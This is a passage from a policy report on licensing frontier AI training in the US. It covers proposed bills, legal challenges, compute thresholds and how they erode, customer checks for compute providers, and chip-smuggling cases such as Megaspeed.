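An emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's avoids that problem because it requires evidence first, but the evidence may come too late. If a company takes a week to notice a breach and its verifier takes three more days to report it, thieves could have copied the parameters long before the secretary signs an order. The power is more useful against a danger that builds over months, such as a model that gets steadily better at helping to design weapons.

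In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that as training gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build a given model, and no licensing agency will be able to stop them all. They would rather strengthen defenses where attacks happen, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities. Their argument is persuasive for abilities that soon become cheap to develop, but weaker for the first model with a dangerous ability. That model would probably come from one of the few companies that can pay for a very large run, and delaying it would give defenders time to prepare.

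A delay also postpones the benefits. In early September 2026, Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a think tank in Washington, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake that would hold back medicine, science and productivity (ITIF 2026). When Casar and Sanders unveiled their bill later that month, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. Castro and Casar disagree partly about how much of the benefit depends on the next generation of models, since hospitals and laboratories can still find new uses for existing models.

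### Small developers and market power

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect licensing to concentrate the market. Large companies can pay lawyers and wait for approval more easily than startups can. If most applications then depend on two or three models, a single flaw could affect them all, so licensing could create a new safety risk.

How serious this is depends mainly on where lawmakers set the threshold. A developer that can pay about $192 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP can probably afford an application too. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for even bigger spenders, companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover runs costing about $19 million, including those of startups and some public research projects. If the cost of such a run fell by a third each year, it would drop below $4 million in four years, and a fixed threshold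 would cover many more startups and public projects.

Licensing could also hurt a small company that never trains a large model. Under ControlAI's plan, a regional cloud provider with 13 servers would need staff to track chips and check customers. It would compete with hyperscalers that can spread the same costs over hundreds of thousands of chips. Simpler registration for small facilities would reduce this burden but would give the regulator less information about them.

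### Capture and political pressure

Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made many critics suspicious, because established companies can benefit from a rule they helped write and their competitors find hard to meet. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), warn that licensing could undermine competition in this way. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise advise against creating a regulator that could be misused to concentrate power in a few companies.

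Both ControlAI's agency and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would depend on industry money. ControlAI would fund its regulator through fees, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so verifiers might compete by being easy to satisfy. The act tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing the license, and a yearly GAO report on the verifiers' independence. Having the government assign a verifier to each developer would further reduce the incentive to be lenient.

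An administration might also capture a regulator, as a company might. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials can use a power meant for security to pressure a company over its policies. An administration that controlled training licenses could delay one until a developer dropped a usage restriction or changed how its model discussed politics. Commissioners from both parties would make this harder, but only if the President could not dismiss them at will. The FRONTIER Act limits the danger by requiring the secretary to identify an imminent catastrophic risk and defend the finding before a judge.

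### What officials can judge

Guha and colleagues doubt that the government has the technical expertise to run a licensing system, and they note that experts have not agreed on what a safe model is or how to test for one. An agency without a good test might fall back on checking documents, and developers would then learn to write better documents without necessarily making safer models. Guha and colleagues see more promise in requiring companies to report harmful incidents, which would give officials the knowledge they lack.

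Supporters reply that regulators in other fields also started out knowing less than the companies. Putting the burden of proof on the applicant helps, because a developer that cannot explain its safety plan does not get a license. But officials still have to recognize a bad explanation. Fees could pay for better salaries, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department draw on panels of experts when it licenses verifiers. Amodei proposes independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would see more than an official reading an application, though they could grow close to the people they evaluate.

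Officials could spend a few years collecting incident reports and test results, then write license conditions based on what had gone wrong. This would produce better conditions, but it assumes that the early incidents are small enough to learn from.

### Developers abroad

Casar says some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. A developer might move its training elsewhere, or a Chinese competitor might overtake it. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

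Moving a large training run abroad is hard but possible. A developer would need tens of thousands of accelerators at one foreign site, and in 2026 customers had booked much of providers' capacity months ahead. Export rules would not always prevent the move, since an American developer can still equip its own data center in Malaysia or Singapore without an export license. To address this, Congress could apply the training license to American companies wherever they train, and to any developer that wants to sell in the American market.

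These licensing proposals would not bind a Chinese developer that trained on its own chips and sold at home. Sanders and Casar would use export controls to slow such developers while the United States sought an international ban. Their argument is strongest if the United States has a large lead, because a delay of a few months would then matter little. A license that took 18 months, like a reactor permit, would be much harder to defend than one that took four weeks.

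### What existing US law allows

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and no statute requires permission to train a large model. The government has instead used parts of several older laws.

The Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from industry. President Biden used it in October 2023 to issue Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures for the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would include runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had adopted the rule.

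A future president could order such reports again, but the law does not let officials forbid a training run because of what a company reports. The maximum penalty for refusing to provide information is small, a fine of $10,000 and a year in prison. The act's better-known power to put defense orders first could temporarily divert accelerators from a private run. Using that power only to stop a run, without a real defense order, would invite a lawsuit.

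Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then prohibit transactions that involve a foreign interest. This power could cover a Chinese company renting accelerators in Virginia, which the November export rule does not. It would be harder to apply to an American developer training in its own data center, because the transaction may involve no foreign interest. The Act also exempts informational materials, and a developer that published its model could argue that the exemption protects it.

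Export controls can delay the release of a finished model. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes Representative Ted Lieu's complaint that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over their hacking abilities. The controls were written for technology that crosses borders or reaches foreigners, and they did not stop the company from training the models. A June 2026 executive order also invites developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

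An agency could try to stretch one of these laws into a general license, but courts have become less willing to accept that. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A rule that stopped the country's largest AI companies from training would face both problems.

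Congress has ample power over interstate commerce, and the FRONTIER Act invokes this power by repeating the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" throughout its definitions. A new law would still need to guide the agency, because courts require Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" when it lets them make rules. Courts rarely strike down a law for lacking one, but a law that let a department choose any trigger, with prison for those who cross it, would be more vulnerable to a challenge than one that set a number and the reasons for changing it.

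### Whether the First Amendment protects a model

A developer could also challenge a licensing requirement as a limit on free speech. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that requiring a license to publish encryption source code online was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not bar the government from regulating what the code does.

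Model parameters are harder to classify as protected speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of parameters and understand an idea from them, as programmers can with code. A developer can respond that the parameters produce text, and that it chose the data and training methods to shape what that text expresses. Courts have not even settled whether the output is protected. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech.

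The government could most easily defend a licensing rule against a free-speech challenge if the rule were based on the number of operations used in training. Such a rule applies equally to a model of protein structures and a model of political speeches, and running accelerators looks more like operating a machine than like speaking. If a court treated the rule as an incidental limit on speech, the government would have to show that it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than necessary. A condition meant to prevent theft of a dangerous model could meet that test, but a condition about the opinions a model may express probably could not.

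Licensing publication is riskier for the government because it resembles requiring permission to print a book. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such systems to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a judge and make the censor prove its case. Anthropic's draft bill fits these conditions fairly well because the Commerce Department must go to court before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary but lets an order take effect before the secretary has met it. ControlAI's plan does not describe an appeal, so Congress would have to add one before safely applying the plan to models that developers want to publish.

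## Compute thresholds and dual use

A licensing rule that sets a threshold in computing operations may be the easiest kind to defend in court, but lawmakers still have to choose the threshold, what counts toward it, and whether it applies to a training run, a facility or a customer.

### What a threshold can measure

A run threshold applies to the total operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train one model. A facility threshold applies to the speed (FLOP per second) of a cluster or data center, whether or not anyone trains a large model there. A customer threshold applies to the capacity that a provider supplies to a company or group of companies.

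The same cluster can fall under one rule but not another. Suppose an operator in France has 5,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second, and rents them all to a European developer for a 90-day run. At 40 percent of peak, the run uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table does not consider which country's law would apply.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | This cluster | Above the threshold? |
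|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Run | 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Run | 10^26 operations | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| ControlAI's plan | Facility | 10^17 FLOP per second | 4.9 × 10^18 | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Facility | 10^20 operations per second | 4.9 × 10^18 | No |
| November 2026 export rule | Customer | 12 million TPP for companies from China and other listed countries | None | No |

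If the developer stopped after 45 days, the run would total 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU threshold. If the operator then rented 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, the rental would exceed the export threshold, even if the company trained nothing on them.

A cluster at Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for facilities, running at 40 percent of peak performance, would take 29 days to reach the order's threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations. A developer with half as many chips could finish the same run in 58 days and would have to report the run but not the cluster.

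*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set compute thresholds. These four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the strictest would license or monitor groups of 16 H100s. Two of them would license or monitor runs starting at 10^25 FLOP, but their facility limits are 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second. The lower limit, which is also ControlAI's, is too low for a practical run of that size. A site at the higher limit, running at 40 percent of peak, could finish one in about nine and a half months. The higher limit makes a secret run easier but spares sites with up to about 1,000 H100s.

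### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds both date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the lower threshold covers models of roughly that scale. The higher threshold was meant for the next generation.

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, and a California bill, SB 1047, adopted it in February 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) describes how legislators later added a second test, which required the computing to cost more than $100 million. As training got cheaper, fewer models just above 10^26 would have met that test. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25.

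Neither figure marks a known point at which models become dangerous. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that no research had found models above 10^26 FLOP particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the 10^26 figure as a rough way to cover the models that would follow GPT-4.

### Counting the operations

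For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula based on the model's size becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute from the chips used and the time they ran, or by any other method that is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

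The European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, and gives examples.

| Work | Counts toward the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) before release | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
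| Training a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model to score this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments in generating synthetic data | No |

The rule on discarded data can determine whether a model is covered. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used another model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best trillion as part of its training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. If only the kept tokens counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24.

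Reinforcement learning makes the count less certain. A model makes many attempts at a problem and software rewards the successful ones, and producing those attempts can take much of the computing. Under the Commission's general rule, the attempts appear to count, but its examples do not include them. The question now matters more. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, developers once used about 1 percent of their training compute after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent.

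Developers also disagree about how to count interrupted runs. If a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, a formula based on tokens can count each token once, while one based on chip-hours normally includes the repeated work. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the token formula.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a company could weaken the model's safeguards with less than 10^23.

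Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model doing automated research discovers a design that lets its successor be trained with less compute than the threshold. If US states answered such questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

### The case for thresholds

A developer can estimate training compute before the run, when there is no model to test. Pistillo and colleagues add that officials can check the compute figure after training.

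A high threshold also exempts most developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A university that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP can tell it is exempt without hiring an evaluator.

The main alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

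Pistillo and colleagues treat a compute threshold as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and they want governments to be able to update it. The EU system works somewhat like this. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This discretion limits the harm from a poorly chosen threshold, but officials first have to find out about the smaller model without relying on the threshold.

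### How better methods erode a threshold

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to get the same result. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same result will take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU threshold.

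Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given AI capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on research from 2024, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found annual reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten, but calls its method quite unreliable. At the extremes, Gundlach estimates 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI, estimates 60.

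| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after two years for a result that took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

These studies partly measure different things. Gundlach holds training data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. MIRI tracks the cheapest models to reach a given level of ability, so its figure can include those gains, which may be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress, though changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

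The gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could explain most of the improvement from 2017 to 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both helped large runs more than small ones. If later progress works the same way, small developers will gain less from it than the averages suggest. Even at Gundlach's low rate, though, 10^25 would be enough within five years to match a run at a 10^26 threshold today.

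The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. It estimated that two models exceeded 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, with much less certainty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. These counts are a minimum for late 2026 because they exclude more than a year of new models.

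Projections give a rough idea of the current total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its main scenario, and about 10 and 80 in its slow and fast scenarios. For 10^25, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Counts of existing models are also uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put OpenAI's GPT-4.5, listed at 6.4 × 10^25, above 10^26.

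A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing efficient models that can do what once took 10^26 FLOP. Governments cannot fix both problems by changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds must come down as it gets cheaper to train catastrophically dangerous models. It adds that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train one.

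The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it, and can do so without a new act of parliament. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change as of April 2026.

### Computing after training

A run threshold works best when training largely determines what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and usually does better with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at math and coding, although Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

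The extra computing can be cheap for one user. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picks the best, it needs 2 × 10^18 operations, or 10,000 times as many. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do this in 84 minutes, for about $3.85 at October 2026 neocloud prices. Real systems often run less efficiently, but the user might still pay only a few dollars. None of this computing counts toward the training total.

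Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per answer. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a developer could stay far below a compute threshold for a single training run.

Facility and customer thresholds cover this kind of use because they apply to chips whatever the chips are used for. A person asking one hard question would stay below them, but a company answering a million such questions a month would need about 1,950 H100s, more than the facility limit in either of the two international proposals.

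### Separating harmless users from dangerous ones

Scientists, companies and weapons developers use the same chips, so thresholds based on capacity also cover many harmless users. For example, if the chips in Isambard-AI, Britain's public research machine, are about as fast as H100s, its capacity is more than 50 times ControlAI's data-center threshold.

A threshold on training-run compute can also miss dangerous models. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a specialized model that helped someone design a pathogen could fall well below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would also have covered models for medical research.

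Governments could try to separate these users in three ways, each of which requires different information.

| Remedy | What the government needs to know | How a user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt harmless uses | What each exempt customer is running | Declare one use and switch to another |
| Ask providers to classify workloads | Whether the provider's methods and reports are reliable | Disguise the work, split it among providers or buy chips |
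| Regulate developers by size or spending | Who owns a developer and how much it spends on AI | Hide spending in affiliates, or build a dangerous model cheaply |

#### Exempting uses

An exemption is easiest to draft for a narrow task, such as weather forecasting or the recommender systems that the November export rule excludes. It is much harder to draft for a language model that can both write advertisements and search for software flaws.

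Legal definitions of a use can also cover more than lawmakers expect. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to write risk plans for AI that affected people's access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it could have applied to a business that posted a job opening on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. An exemption defined as broadly could cover work the government meant to control.

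#### Classifying workloads

A compute provider can learn something about a job without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it can measure their power use and network traffic. The chips in a large training run typically work in sync for weeks, while a chatbot's load tends to rise and fall with the number of users. These patterns could help a provider flag large training runs, though reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because it mixes training with generating text.

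A provider can learn little about a model's purpose from its traffic patterns. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins can produce the same traffic, so the provider would also need either to know who the customer is and what it plans to do, or to inspect the customer's data.

Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms if dangerous work is rare. Suppose 1,000 customers rent large clusters and five of them are doing prohibited work. If a test finds all five but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, officials would have to investigate about 25 customers, about 20 of them harmless.

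Checking inference is harder still. Ansari notes that training customers are usually identifiable companies that sign up for long jobs, whereas inference requests arrive in huge numbers, often from other software, and inspecting each one threatens users' privacy. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a technically capable state that ran the system itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

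#### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company instead of the model or its use. Their sample law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten US companies at the frontier. Weather services and universities could use large clusters without being covered.

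A law that regulates the company could also cover risks that do not come from any single model. A company might keep one model that acts independently but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has this knowledge. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone. The law could also address stolen research secrets and disloyal employees. Officials would not have to decide when an updated model counts as new.

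The government would still need reliable accounts. A developer might spread its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because the industry has so few large developers.

A more serious weakness is that a well-funded newcomer could train one model above 10^26 FLOP and possibly stay under $1 billion and remain exempt. At October 2026 neocloud prices, five runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $962 million. A developer would also pay for staff and experiments, but even a project with as much extra computing as Apertus 1.5 would spend about $870 million on computing for one such run.

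Lawmakers could combine a compute threshold with tests of company size, as the FRONTIER Act does. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a similar mix is a sensible intermediate step.

They also concede that a spending rule would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers. Governments might then consider strict limits on owning and using powerful models, but the authors warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They have more confidence in large investments to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

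## Following compute through its supply chain

Limits on data centers, customers and developers work only if officials can find out who holds and uses the chips. This is hardest when the chips' owner, the data center and the user are in different countries, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that the US Justice Department was investigating in late 2026.

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) traces its later owners. In March 2023, all the shares went to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By November, they belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean, James Tan, and Huang was no longer listed as a director. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* summarizes what the New York Times found about Megaspeed's chips. Most came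 from the US branch of a Chinese company that had been penalized for supplying technology to the military. The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, and customers in China may have used them remotely.

No government's records cover the whole supply chain. Singapore's company register lists shareholders, Malaysian customs can record a shipment, and US officials can ask Nvidia about its sales. Only the company that runs the machines is likely to know who is using them, and if it rents them out through a reseller, even it may not know.

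### Customer checks

American banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power make similar checks.

| Step | What the provider does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Collects the company's name, address, directors and proof of incorporation, and checks them against government registries | A real company can act for someone else |
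| Ultimate ownership | Identifies everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or substantially controls it | Share records may not show who is in control |
| Intended use | Asks for the purpose and about anyone who will sublease the chips | The provider can't easily check the answer |
| Volume | Converts chip-hours into FLOP and keeps a running total | A customer may use several providers |
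| Refusal | Turns away customers that the rules exclude, and cuts off those that skip the checks | The provider loses the business |
| Reporting | Tells the government about customers that match a high-risk profile | The profile may also fit harmless customers |
| Records | Keeps files on approvals and refusals for later investigations | The files contain only what the provider learned |

Establishing ownership is probably the hardest step. After November 2023, a provider applying the 25 percent test would have identified James Tan. The control test could also have covered Alice Huang, whom a provider would have missed if it read only the share register. When Singapore's government described its 2025 investigation, it identified her as Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its key controllers. It suspected that she had understated her role but found too little evidence of a crime. Megaspeed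 says she left in August 2025.

Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners to make this step easier. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

A customer's funding can be a better warning sign. Under the proposal, a provider could cut off a customer that doesn't explain unclear funding. Megaspeed's total assets grew about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to WSVN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. Growth that fast can be innocent in a boom, but a supplier has good reason to ask where the money came from.

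Egan and Heim suggested an initial volume threshold equal to the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of that total. A customer running 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak would reach the first warning after about 31 days, the second after 49 and the threshold after 61. But billing records show how long the customer rented the chips, not how much of their capacity was used. A provider that assumed full speed would record the threshold as crossed after 25 days.

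Providers would rarely need to wait for a warning. Orders this large usually go through sales staff, and Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. The harder problem is a customer that divides its work among providers. Competing providers could look for such customers by comparing customer lists, although antitrust law may restrict this. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let them find the customers they share without revealing the others.

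The banking precedent also shows the need for enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Compliance cost American financial companies an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim think checks on compute would cost far less because they would involve only a few providers and customers, but this depends on keeping the threshold high.

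### What else a provider could do

A government might ask a provider to do more than check identities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for providers: protecting models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and denying service to those that break the rules. It compares providers with airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and can refuse boarding.

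Billing and traffic data can help a provider recognize a large training run, but they don't show which data went into the model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. The provider would have to see the developer's code and data to check either. Enforcing a license condition about testing would therefore require another inspector, or new methods that let a developer prove what it did without revealing its secrets.

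Some developers own their data centers or belong to the same company as their compute provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use. But a company checking itself has less reason to report a problem than an independent provider, so a regulator would need its own access to the records.

### The 2024 identification proposal

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers. Both would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024).

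Providers would also have had to report deals that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this duty would have applied if the provider knew of the training or was aware that it was highly probable, and that officials could infer such awareness from deliberate ignorance. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have helped officials find a domestic developer that needed a training license.

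In February 2026, a tracker of federal regulations still showed no final version of the Commerce Department's proposed rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the two executive orders behind the proposal. President Trump has revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The order behind the identity checks dates from his first term, and a March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo still listed it among the measures against foreign hacking. BIS could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the training reports.

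Because the rule is not final, it places no general duty on American providers to establish who is behind each foreign account. They must still obey sanctions and export controls, which forbid dealings with certain people and companies. More specific checks apply to advanced chips abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that in June 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they must find out where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Holland & Knight (2026) gives resellers the same advice. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the November rule on remote access extends ownership checks to data centers and foreign foundries.

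A headquarters test is easier to apply than a test of personal control, but it can be misleading. Nvidia said a company based outside China fully owned and operated Megaspeed, and that it had no Chinese shareholders. If that was true, Megaspeed would have passed as a Singaporean customer whoever actually ran it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to identify the ultimate beneficial owners as well.

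Congress may fill part of the remaining gap. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Providers would have to know much more about their users to comply.

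### Documented cases of diversion

Investigators look for physical diversion, in which someone ships chips to a forbidden destination, and for remote use of chips by restricted companies. Prosecutors have mostly brought cases about shipments, which leave invoices and customs records.

| Case | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese nationals | Smuggled chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia | Indicted in November 2025 |
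| A co-founder of Supermicro and two others | Sent about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia | Charged in March 2026, with the co-founder's trial due in March 2027 |
| A man in California | Smuggled more than $300 million of Nvidia chips to China | Arrested in 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Moved or rented out about $2 billion of Nvidia chips for Chinese companies | Under criminal investigation in November 2026; denies wrongdoing |

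The server maker Supermicro says it was a victim of the alleged scheme, and prosecutors did not charge it, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the 2025 indictment.

The Megaspeed investigation has been slow. Commerce opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company the next month, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June, but a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department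 had given permission. A ban on selling to one company has little effect if its subsidiaries can still buy, so sellers have to check buyers' names against a current list of the companies in each corporate group.

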